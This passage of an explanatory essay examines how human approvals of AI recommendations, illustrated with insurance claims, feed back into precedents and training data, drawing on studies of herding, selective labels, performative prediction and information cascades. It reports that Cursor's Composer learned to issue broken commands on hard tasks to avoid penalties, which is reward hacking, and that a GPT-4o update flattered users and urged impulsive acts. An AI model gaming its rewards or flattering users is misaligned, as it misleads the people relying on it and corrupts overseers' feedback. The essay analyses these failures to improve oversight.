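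Metales and colleagues then added a note that all the reports were reprints of one story. Phi4's responses hardly changed, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had accepted 76 percent of the claims, now accepted none. A capable model may discount repeated approvals correctly if the record shows that they share a source, which an ordinary precedent file does not.

### How stored cases spread errors

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that look up similar past cases before acting. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path, and a third identified attacks on computer networks. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output.

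Each agent began with a small set of examples. The researchers then compared four rules for adding its own finished work.

| What the agent stored | Hospital records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matched the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

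The second row, where the agent stores everything, represents an office whose staff approve every recommendation. For two of the three agents, this was clearly worse than never adding a case. The last row is the best argument for precedents. Xiong and colleagues call it human evaluation, but they simulated the human by checking each output against the right answer, so it shows what a reviewer who never errs could achieve.

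To measure how errors spread, researchers ran a driving agent again with the correct path substituted for each stored output. The gap between the two runs measures the damage done by stored mistakes. It widened over time when the agent stored everything or relied on the language model's judgment, but gradually closed with strict checking.

Deleting a bad precedent may not remove its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a deleted error can return. An agent infers a faulty rule from past cases and acts on it, which produces new cases that fit the rule. When someone deletes the rule, the agent infers it again from those cases. In the office, the rule might be "leaks from this model are burst valves", and the fourteen paid claims would remain after its deletion.

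One study compared agents that stored different kinds of information, using three models on three sets of simulated tasks. Agents that kept raw records of their actions and whether those actions worked succeeded on 53.5 percent of new tasks, while agents that kept only inferred rules succeeded on 49.0 percent. The best design kept the records, wrote guidance for each task when needed and then discarded the guidance. It succeeded on 59.9 percent. In one setting, storing that guidance instead cut success from 54.7 to 26.7 percent.

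The evidence that errors regenerate is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that rules derived from cases influenced by a suspect rule were more often suspect themselves, but the difficulty of the tasks could explain why both rules were suspect. The agents also learned whether each task had succeeded, which made the raw records useful. An insurance file that records an approval but no laboratory finding lacks that information.

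### Visible counts and herding

A counter shows only how popular a precedent is. The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues isolates this route. For each of 13 models, they ran one population of 1,440 simulated agents that saw no counts and sixteen populations of 720 that did, for a total of 168,480 agents. Every agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres, and chose four of the 48 song titles to read and possibly recommend.

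The models' average shift was nine or four times the human figure, depending on the order of the list. The human figure comes from Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which participants downloaded unfamiliar songs. Hashemi and colleagues measured the shift as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become more different.

Early choices had a lasting influence. The table shows how strongly a song's later popularity correlated with its share of the first 30 agents' recommendations and with its appeal, measured over the whole run, to agents who saw no counts. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction.

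| Population | Random order: first 30 | Random order: appeal | Popular first: first 30 | Popular first: appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Other models, average | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Human populations also tended to recover from a bad start. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab groups that saw counts, the second half of the choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than the first half did. The models did not consistently improve in this way, and when popular songs were listed first, their average change was close to zero. They might still have recovered in longer runs.

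Capability was strongly associated with weaker herding, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between a model's capability score and its divergence when popular songs came first. Today's leading models are more capable than any in the experiment and may herd less. But less susceptible models did not always recover, and because the 13 models differed in many ways, the experiment cannot establish that capability itself caused the weaker herding.

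A human approver changes this process because a recommendation raises the count only if she accepts it. If she accepts everything, the process is the same as in the experiment. If she judges each case from its file, her rejections keep some errors out of the count, and the Music Lab result gives some reason to hope that people would correct a count that had come to favor the wrong option. There is less reason to hope for this if she sees the same count, especially on a screen that lists the most approved option first.

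The approver also judges only what the assistant shows her. In the song experiment, counts affected which titles an agent opened, and a song that nobody opened could not gain recommendations, however good its lyrics. An approver who came after that step could reject popular songs but could not approve songs the agents had never opened. This matters little when the only choices are to pay or hold, since rejecting one implies the other. It matters more when the assistant chooses which five of a hundred claims to send for a fraud check. Hashemi and colleagues did not test mixed groups of people and models, so the size of the human correction is unknown.

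### Standing permissions

"Don't ask again" removes later decisions from the approver but, unlike the other routes, gives the AI no new reason to believe anything. A Claude Code user who lets one Python script run can save a rule that allows every Python script, including ones that Claude has not yet written.

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much because interpreters can run almost any code. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62 percent had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive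 sessions started in bypass mode.

An insurer's version might be a rule to pay any leak claim below £500 for this dishwasher. After 40 more claims, the log shows 41 payments under human authority, but a person judged only one of them. If the software also files the other 40 as approved precedents, the assistant treats them as support for paying the next claim above £500. The rule also meant that nobody had a chance to reject any of those 40 claims, and a rejection is usually far more informative than an approval.

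Narrow rules can be sensible. Permission to list the files in a folder, for example, spares the user many pointless prompts and carries little risk. A rule becomes a problem when it covers more than the user considered. Anthropic's auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it runs, but it leaves the settings file unchanged, so those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

### When reusing an approved case is sound

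Keeping precedents saves claims handlers from investigating the same valve from scratch every week, and Xiong and colleagues' results show that well-checked cases can make an agent much better. How much an office gains depends on how well its approvals separate right recommendations from wrong ones.

A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose that claims now differ in their causes. For 80 percent of them, the assistant copies the decision from a similar approved case, and the copy is wrong whenever the original was. It judges the rest afresh and gets 20 percent of those wrong. Approved claims join the store, and approvers catch copied errors as often as fresh ones. Let *s* be the share of stored cases that are wrong, *e* the assistant's error rate and *r* the likelihood ratio of an approval. In the long run,

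$$e = 0.8s + 0.04, \qquad \frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{e}{1-e}.$$

| Approver | Ratio *r* | Assistant's long-run error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 1 | 20% |
| Like a Claude Code tester after 50 or more prompts | 1.05 | 17% |
| Like the average tester | 1.16 | 14% |
| Follows a file of accuracy 0.7 | 2.33 | 6% |

Even weak scrutiny helps, because a new approver reviews a case each time it is copied. However, the approver in the last row rejects almost a third of recommendations, and most of those she rejects are sound. She also has less reason to continue as the assistant becomes more accurate. Once it is right 94 percent of the time, a handler with a 70 percent file does better on each claim by deferring to it. If everyone defers, unchecked errors enter the store again and the error rate gradually rises back towards 20 percent.

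The model also underestimates how often approvers will miss copied errors. A mistake reaches the store because an approver missed it, so it is likely to be a kind that is hard to spot. The next approver will probably miss it too, particularly if the screen shows a matching precedent.

An approved case can therefore be reused as evidence when something other than the assistant's recommendation supports the approval, such as a handler's own reading of the file or, better, a laboratory finding. That support counts only once, however often the case comes up. The new claim must also share the features that made the old decision right. Two leaks from the same dishwasher model may look identical in photographs but have different causes if the manufacturer changed the seal between the two units.

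Xiong and colleagues found many stored cases that closely matched a new task but guided the agent badly. Deciding which cases to delete requires the same outside evidence as deciding which to add. Deleting cases with poor past results raised accuracy on hospital records from 38.9 to 42.7 percent when the correct answers determined which cases to delete. When a language model judged the cases instead, deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 percent.

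Precedent has a different role when a question, such as whether a valve weakened by limescale "burst", has no factual answer to discover. An approved case then records a decision about what the policy means, and following it treats customers with the same damage alike. Setting that precedent takes only one deliberate ruling by someone with the authority to make it, which fourteen approvals from handlers who never noticed the question do not provide.

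## Approvals that become training data

An insurer can also use its approved dishwasher claims to train the assistant, which changes the model itself and not only what it reads.

Developers can train a model on a handler's clicks in several ways. They can have the model imitate approved recommendations. They can also use reinforcement learning, which treats an approval as a reward and a rejection as a penalty, and makes the model more likely to produce whatever earned rewards. Some developers train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as the reward.

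An approval may record very little about what the person thought of the suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a programming assistant that suggests code as a person types. If the programmer presses Tab, the software logs the suggestion as accepted. If ten seconds pass without a Tab, or the programmer edits something else, it logs a rejection. Both labels go straight into training. The software therefore logs a rejection when a programmer spends eleven seconds checking a good suggestion, and an acceptance when a programmer presses Tab on a bad one by reflex.

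A stored precedent can affect the next similar claim, but a training example has no effect until the next training run. The delay can be short. Cursor trains its programming agent, Composer, on the reactions of real users and releases a new version every five hours, according to a summary by daily.dev. Training also affects less similar cases, such as claims for washing machines, and is harder to undo. The developer usually has to retrain the model or return to an earlier version and lose whatever else the model has learned since.

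The data a developer excludes from training also matters. AI Beat (2026) reports that Composer learned to issue broken commands on hard tasks. Its training data had originally excluded malformed outputs, so a broken command carried no penalty, while a real attempt risked one. Cursor argues that such tricks are harder to get away with when real users judge the work, and that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". That is plausible for a broken command, which any user will notice, but if an assistant misreads an insurance exclusion and every handler approves the result, nobody files a bug report.

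### Outcomes that nobody sees

An insurer could train on what later turned out to be true instead of on approvals, but the approvals would still determine which outcomes it sees. This is the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the result. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives the example of a bank, which never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive diagnostic test.

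Suppose the insurer collects the failed part for laboratory testing only after it pays a claim. Out of 100 claims, staff pay 80 and hold 20, and the laboratory finds worn seals in 8 of the 80. The number of wrong decisions could be from 8 to 28, because nobody knows how many of the held claims were valid. If the assistant becomes too strict about older machines and staff follow its advice, no part from an older machine reaches the laboratory, and the training data contain no evidence of the mistake.

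A common correction gives more weight to known outcomes from cases that resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such methods often fail even when the data include everything the decision makers knew. If staff hold every claim on an older machine, for example, there are no paid claims on such machines to weight more heavily. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling the gap with the experts' own decisions where the experts consistently agree. In simulations in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), a method of this kind performed best in every case except "its failure mode". In an approval loop, however, the experts may agree because they all saw the same recommendation, and their agreement would then enter the training data as if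 it were the truth.

Disagreement between experts can be useful because one may approve a case that another would refuse, which reveals some borderline outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data* relies on this. A shared assistant reduces the disagreement. If an insurer's strict and lenient handlers both defer to it, the insurer loses the outcomes that only the lenient ones would have revealed. The missing outcomes also affect tests of a replacement system. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

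### Models that shape their own data

Decisions can keep some data from being observed, as with selective labels, and predictions can change the data that are observed. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use generates, but that does not make it a good model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there give no reason to change the model, even if a better one exists.

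Suppose that staff working alone would approve payment on 40 percent of some class of claims, but the assistant predicts 80 percent. Staff give its prediction a weight *w* and their own view the rest, and the insurer retrains the assistant on the resulting approval rate. Each new prediction is then

$$(1-w)\times 40 + w\times \text{the previous prediction}.$$

If *w* is 0.5, the prediction falls from 80 percent to 60, then 50, then 45, and soon gets close to 40. If *w* is 0.9, it is still about 54 percent after ten rounds. If staff defer completely, *w* is 1, so the prediction stays at 80 percent and every new batch of data confirms it.

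Earlier convergence results mostly required the model's influence to be small. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can also work when the influence is very strong, as long as some part of the outcome does not depend on the model. The developer has to keep the model's outputs from growing with each round, and retraining preserves the ranking of the options but not their exact values. In Hardt's example, clicks on a platform depend 90 percent on how prominently it displays an item and 10 percent on the item's quality, yet repeated training eventually ranks items by quality.

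This is encouraging for offices whose staff defer often but not always. However, the judgments staff make independently of the model may be wrong. If staff approved 40 percent of the claims because they had misread the policy before the assistant arrived, retraining would converge on their misreading.

Predictive policing is an older case of such a loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one police officer and two neighbourhoods with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day a ball is drawn at random and returned to the urn, and the officer patrols the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour is added. Nothing is added for the neighbourhood that wasn't patrolled. The more balls a neighbourhood has, the more often it is patrolled, which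 leads to more discovered crimes and more balls of its colour.

If the crime rates are equal, the share of patrols settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If the rates are 10 and 11 percent, the neighbourhood with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, but this takes a very long time because the rates are so close. In the model, the number of balls in the leading colour has to grow about 2,000-fold for the other colour's relative share to halve. The more practical danger is that early luck keeps influencing patrols for years.

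Crimes that residents report enter the data regardless of where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the feedback but do not remove it. Estimated drug crime would justify sending 56.7 percent of patrols to one of two Oakland neighbourhoods. When the simulated urn used only crimes that officers discovered, that share moved towards 100 percent. When residents' reports have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives about 60 percent.

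Their remedy is to discard some of the records. If the officer visits a neighbourhood 90 percent of the time, the system drops 90 percent of the crimes discovered there and only 10 percent of those discovered in the other neighbourhood. In simulations, the patrols then settled around the true crime rates. An insurer whose assistant chooses which claims to investigate for fraud could make a similar correction, but only if it investigates some claims of every type, because weighting can't replace outcomes that were never collected.

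### Ten rounds of training on approvals

The damage that careless approval does in training depends on which mistakes it lets through. Suppose that 10 percent of the assistant's recommendations are initially wrong. Half of these errors are visible, and reviewers catch 13.6 percent of them, the average rate in the Claude Code test. Reviewers never catch the other half, which are in a blind spot, such as an exclusion that all the staff misread. They approve every correct recommendation. The insurer trains each new version only on approved recommendations, and each version makes both kinds of error as often as they appear in its training data.

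Each round, 86.4 percent of the visible errors pass review, along with everything else. After *n* rounds the shares are

$$\text{visible} = \frac{0.05\times 0.864^n}{0.95+0.05\times 0.864^n}, \qquad \text{blind spot} = \frac{0.05}{0.95+0.05\times 0.864^n}.$$

| Rounds of training | Visible errors | Blind-spot errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 5.0% | 9.4% |
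| 5 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 5.2% | 5.5% |

Repetition makes up for a low catch rate, because each new version of the model goes through the same weak filter. Even at the 5 percent catch rate of tired testers, visible errors would fall to about 3.1 percent after ten rounds. But the share of blind-spot errors rises slightly as the other mistakes disappear.

Errors therefore persist more because the reviewers share a blind spot than because their catch rate is low. If the insurer doubled the catch rate for visible errors, the total after ten rounds would be 5.5 percent instead of 6.4. If it instead sent one recommendation in ten to a reviewer with different training, who caught half of the blind-spot errors, the total would be 4.4 percent.

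Research on synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model, suggests the same thing. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) reports regression experiments in which repeated retraining diverged without a filter, but stayed stable and converged on the verifier's "knowledge center" when the data had passed a well-specified verifier. Filtering can therefore keep repeated retraining stable while still limiting the model to what the verifier knows.

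Data from outside the loop can remove blind-spot errors. Hardt shows that if a fixed share of each round's data is correct and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's distance from the truth shrinks by that share every round. Without outside data, the model does not change. If laboratory findings settle one training example in ten, blind-spot errors fall from 5 percent to about 1.7 percent after ten rounds, even without help from reviewers. Errors fall more slowly if the insurer keeps all its old data. With an original data set as large as one round's additions, they are still at about 4.1 percent after ten rounds.

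### When the model exaggerates its training data

A model can exaggerate the mix it learned from, rather than just reproduce it as the ten-round example assumes. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" for 53 percent. An image-recognition AI trained on these 5,000 judgments chose "more sad" for 65 percent of new sets.

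To find out why, they trained the same kind of AI on other labels.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy of the labels | Excess of "more sad" in the labels | Excess in the AI's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| True answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's judgments | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

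The AI exaggerated the same small bias more when the labels were noisier. When the labels were random, the faces didn't help predict them, so the best guess was always the slightly more common answer, and the AI chose "more sad" every time. Careless approvals are also noisy labels. If handlers slightly preferred one reading of "burst" and otherwise approved almost at random, training could teach the AI to always use that reading.

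An accuracy test might not reveal that an AI has amplified the bias in its training data. The AI trained on people's judgments was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the people, although its bias was five times as large as theirs.

Glickman and Sharot then had a new group judge 300 sets each. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed. Their first answers, given before they saw the AI's response to that set, also shifted toward "more sad." They gave that answer for 49.9 percent of sets before working with the AI, 56.3 percent on average while working with it, and 61.4 percent in the last block.

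The bias did not build up when people replaced the AI. People who had studied the first group's answers called 54.8 percent of new sets "more sad", and those who saw this second group's answers showed no detectable change. When participants saw the AI's answers but believed they came from a person, they called 55.3 percent of sets "more sad" in the last block. The AI's stronger bias and its label as an AI both contributed to the effect.

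People can learn good habits from an AI in the same way. In another task, participants estimated what share of dots was moving to the right, and an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The experiments also covered only one round of the loop, because nobody trained a second AI on the last group's answers. People who worked alone lost most of their initial bias with practice, so a loop that kept collecting independent judgments might correct itself.

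Judgments can shift between rounds for other reasons. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. Both waves included the same human-written idea as a control. The researchers' two ratings of it agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement.

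Between the waves, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher out of ten, but the control idea's score had risen by 0.44. The gain disappeared when they corrected for how much each person's rating of the control had shifted. The control's rise could be due to chance, so the evidence for inconsistent ratings is stronger than the evidence for a general upward drift. The study did not identify a cause, and exposure to AI ideas is only one possibility. An insurer could use the same check by putting a few unchanged claims into every round of review. If approval of those claims rises, a higher approval rate for the new assistant may not mean that it has improved.

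### Training on users' approval

Users approve blind-spot errors as often as correct answers, and they approve some errors more often because they like them. If users approve 90 percent of correct answers and 95 percent of flattering wrong ones, ten rounds of training on approved answers raise the share of flattering wrong answers from 5 to about 8 percent.

OpenAI described a real case of this kind in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory worked and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that together they weakened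 the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that separated the causes.

OpenAI's launch tests could miss the same problems as the training. The company had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but their ratings were the same kind of evidence that had helped to train the model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it relied on the users' response and released the update. Three days after the release was complete, it began restoring the previous version. It still had that version, so the change took only about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term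 feedback".

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a mild preference can have a large effect. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score well on a reward learned from people's choices between answers. Suppose that raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it in 55 percent of comparisons. A standard reward model turns this into a reward gap of ln(55/45), or 0.20. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by

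$$e^{0.20\,\beta},$$

where β measures how strongly training pursues the reward. A model that originally agreed with 20 percent of false beliefs would agree with 23 percent at β = 1, about 41 percent at β = 5, and 65 percent at β = 10. The raters' preference is the same in each case. If the model almost never agreed with false beliefs to begin with, training would have little to amplify. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common, and that the gaps changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

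Users still reward agreement. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophancy occurred across leading models and increased users' trust and their preference for the model. Tests by Pulipaka and colleagues showed that developers have not eliminated sycophancy, but the tests do not show how much of it comes from training on approval.

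Training on approval is not the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models, from before to after the training that turns them into assistants. Before that training, every model already gave weight to a claim in the question, and gave it more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But the models rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected until after assistant training, when every version did so. When the user named an alternative, most of the assistants gave up answers they had held firmly as often as ones they had held loosely. Assistant training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the study does not show that training on approval alone caused the change.

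After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to expert testers, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when users' ratings looked good. Shapira and colleagues propose changing the training itself by subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model. This change would not remove the deference that Yao and colleagues found in models before any assistant training.

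## When a wrong decision becomes permanent

An error that has entered a loop's precedents or training data stays there until something contradicts it. Five premises support the claim that this may never happen:

1. Approvals are coarse. An approver records yes or no, but not how sure she is.
2. Private evidence has limited strength, so a strong enough record outweighs any one file.
3. Approvers share a source, such as a single AI recommendation.
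4. Outcomes arrive late or never.
5. Later readers count each approval as an independent judgment.

An early error can become locked in, persisting indefinitely because the process no longer produces or records evidence against it.

A wrong decision can become permanent even when only some of the five conditions hold. The dishwasher office without AI settled on the wrong choice 15.5 percent of the time, although its handlers had independent files and correctly ignored copied decisions. Coarse decisions, weak files and unseen outcomes were enough to cause this. An insurer that removes one of the five conditions may therefore still be left with the wrong decision.

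### Coarse approvals

Bikhchandani and colleagues credit a 1993 paper by Lee with the exact result on finer choices. In Lee's model, people are penalized more the further their choice is from the truth. A wrong cascade is possible when people choose from a finite list, but beliefs converge on the truth if they choose from a continuous scale and each choice reveals a person's exact probability.

An office could move towards such a scale by adding buttons. Suppose that files are 70 percent reliable and that handlers press the button closest to their own probability that the valve is to blame. With four buttons, at 0, 33, 67 and 100 percent, a cascade needs a lead of three files instead of two, and the share of wrong cascades falls from 15.5 to 7.3 percent. With three buttons, at 0, 50 and 100 percent, the office learns nothing, because a single file takes Ann to 70 or 30 percent, and both are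 closer to 50 than to 0 or 100. She presses the middle button whatever she reads, and so does everyone after her. Bikhchandani and colleagues warn that an attractive middle option can have this effect.

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, give an upper limit for rational people. With *n* + 1 equally spaced buttons and even starting odds, the chance that everyone settles on 100 percent when the claim is false is at most

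$$\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{1}{2n-1},$$

where *r* is the probability that the strongest possible opposing file would leave to someone with no other evidence. If *r* is 5 percent, the limit is 5.3 percent with two buttons, about 1 percent with four and 0.3 percent with eleven.

A cascade can form even when approvers enter a probability on a continuous scale. If the form accepts nothing above 75 percent, for example, a cascade can form at 75. Incentives matter too. In Banerjee's original model, only the exactly right choice earned anything, so people's choices did not reveal small differences in their evidence. An approver whose pay and workload depend only on whether she clicks yes has little reason to enter 62 percent, even if that is her actual estimate.

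### Limits on private evidence

Smith and Sørensen showed that a herd ends up right, with probability one, when private evidence has no upper limit. They assume two possible states, independent private signals, and people who all see the whole record of earlier decisions. Private evidence has no upper limit if, for any degree of certainty short of 100 percent in either direction, some signal could take an undecided person beyond it.

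Evidence of limited strength can still prevent most wrong cascades, because a cascade cannot start until the record outweighs the strongest opposing file that might turn up. If an occasional laboratory report is 95 percent reliable, the probability of a wrong cascade is at most 5.3 percent under the two-button limit above, however rare such reports are. If the reports are 99 percent reliable, the maximum is 1 percent.

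These results assume that handlers get the evidence without effort or expense. Suppose that reading a file takes a little effort. Ann reads hers. Bob knows that an opposing file could only bring him to a tie, so he gains nothing by opening it and copies her decision. Everyone after him does the same, and the office is wrong 30 percent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that learning stops even with unlimited evidence if each new signal takes at least some minimum amount of effort or money to get. An approver who can skip the file and an insurer that has to pay for laboratory tests are both in this position.

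Learning can also be very slow even when it eventually succeeds. *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, 2017) shows that the expected time until people stop making the wrong choice can be finite or infinite, depending on how often very strong signals occur. When signals follow a bell curve, people learn much more slowly from one another's choices than they would from one another's signals.

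Every wrong run ends, but very long ones are common enough to make the expected time infinite. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) uses a similar standard from Rosenberg and Vieille, which calls learning efficient if the expected total number of wrong choices is finite. For a broad class of unlimited signals, one can test this by comparing files that would leave an undecided reader a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong to files that would leave a 1 in 10,000 chance. Learning is efficient if, at such extremes, the stronger files are less than ten times as rare as the weaker ones, and inefficient otherwise.

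Brandl and colleagues then ask whether a planner could speed up learning by controlling what each person sees and paying people to choose against the record. Where learning is inefficient without help, no combination of these measures makes it efficient on a finite budget. A precise summary of the record leads people to rely on it, so their choices reveal little about their own signals. A vague summary makes their choices more revealing, but they make more mistakes. A planner with unlimited funds could succeed while paying out almost nothing, since few people would take the payments. A planner who could tell people when to follow their own signals could also succeed. The planner in the main result lacks that power, but an employer has some of it.

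### Who sees whom

Relying on a shared source can prevent people from learning the right choice, even when private evidence is unlimited. *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2008) models people who each see only some earlier choices. If infinitely many later people each have at least some fixed, nonzero chance of seeing nobody outside the same finite group, the probability of a right choice does not approach one, whatever the private signals are like.

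An assistant that shows every approver the same five precedents creates this problem. A strong laboratory report can still lead one handler to decide a claim correctly, but the next handler never sees her decision. Showing everyone the five oldest precedents does no lasting harm if each approver also sees a recent decision and there is no limit to how strong the evidence can be. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that rational people then allow for the influence of the cases everyone sees and eventually learn the truth, though perhaps slowly.

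When evidence is limited, learning fails if everyone sees the whole record, or if nobody sees more than one earlier choice. It succeeds if each person has a small chance of deciding without seeing anyone else's choice, and otherwise sees the whole record. That chance must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that people who decide alone keep appearing. Others don't need to know who they are.

The condition is met if the *n*th handler has a 1/*n* chance of deciding alone. On average, only about seven of the first 1,000 handlers would decide alone, and fewer than one of the next 1,000. The theorem therefore guarantees the right answer in the long run, but doesn't make it likely within the life of a dishwasher model. A higher, constant chance would reveal evidence faster, but the handlers who decided alone would keep making the errors of a lone handler.

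All these theorems assume that private signals are independent given the truth. If every plumber bases their notes on the same misleading checklist, sharing more notes makes the office more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Comparing the answers to related questions can reveal a mistake that no single answer would. *Social Learning of Ranking* (Haddadan and Gao, 2026) studies people who take turns comparing pairs of items. Each pair has its own cascade, which may be wrong, but combining the results for all pairs can still produce a short list that very probably contains the best items. An insurer might use the same method to rank dishwasher models by how often their valves fail. The method depends on the cascades going wrong separately. If one assistant recommends the answer to every comparison and staff defer to it, its mistakes can form a consistent but false ranking.

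### Outcomes and a changing world

Seeing outcomes helps, but people usually see results only for the option they chose. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Cao, Han and Hirshleifer in which option A pays 1 or −1 and option B pays 2 or −2. Everyone sees every earlier choice and its result. If A pays 1 and B looked unpromising at the start, everyone may keep choosing A and never find out that B pays 2.

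*Learning Whom to Trust* (Bontemps and Banerjee, 2026) reports simulations in which social influence can produce a wrong consensus despite regular feedback. The agents choose repeatedly between two options with random rewards, and they give more weight to neighbours who decide confidently. Confidence rises with the strength of the evidence and falls with the time taken to decide. Moderate influence helps groups correct mistakes faster than they would with almost none. Strong influence can lock a whole group into the worse option, even when the agents start with no preference. The simulations contain no data from people, but they are a reason not to assume that feedback will correct an assistant whose recommendations are immediate and confident.

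If outcomes never arrive, a cascade can still end because the record goes out of date. Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998), in *Social learning in a changing world*, add to the basic model a fixed probability ε that the right choice changes after each decision. During a cascade no new evidence arrives, so confidence in the record falls towards fifty-fifty until someone's own signal matters again. Every cascade is therefore temporary. A cascade on one choice can form only if

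$$\varepsilon < q(1-q),$$

which is 21 percent for files of accuracy 0.7. Its length is at most

$$\frac{\ln\big(1-2q(1-q)\big)}{\ln(1-2\varepsilon)}.$$

If the manufacturer's fault has a 1 percent chance of switching between valve and seal before each new claim, no cascade can last longer than about 27 claims. At 0.1 percent, the limit is about 272.

When a cascade ends, people can reconsider their choice, but the next cascade may also be wrong. Choices can also change more often than the facts do. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which a 5 percent chance that the right choice changes produces a more than 9 percent chance that the cascade reverses. According to *Stationary social learning in a changing environment* (2022), even a tiny chance of change sharply limits what people can learn from one another, because someone has to keep collecting fresh information.

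An approval loop may not benefit from this gradual loss of confidence. It happens only if handlers know that the cause could change, and the meaning of an exclusion may stay the same for years. The assistant also makes a new recommendation on every claim. If handlers treat each recommendation as current evidence, their confidence never fades, even though the assistant may have relied on precedents from before the manufacturer changed the seal.

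### Counting copies as evidence

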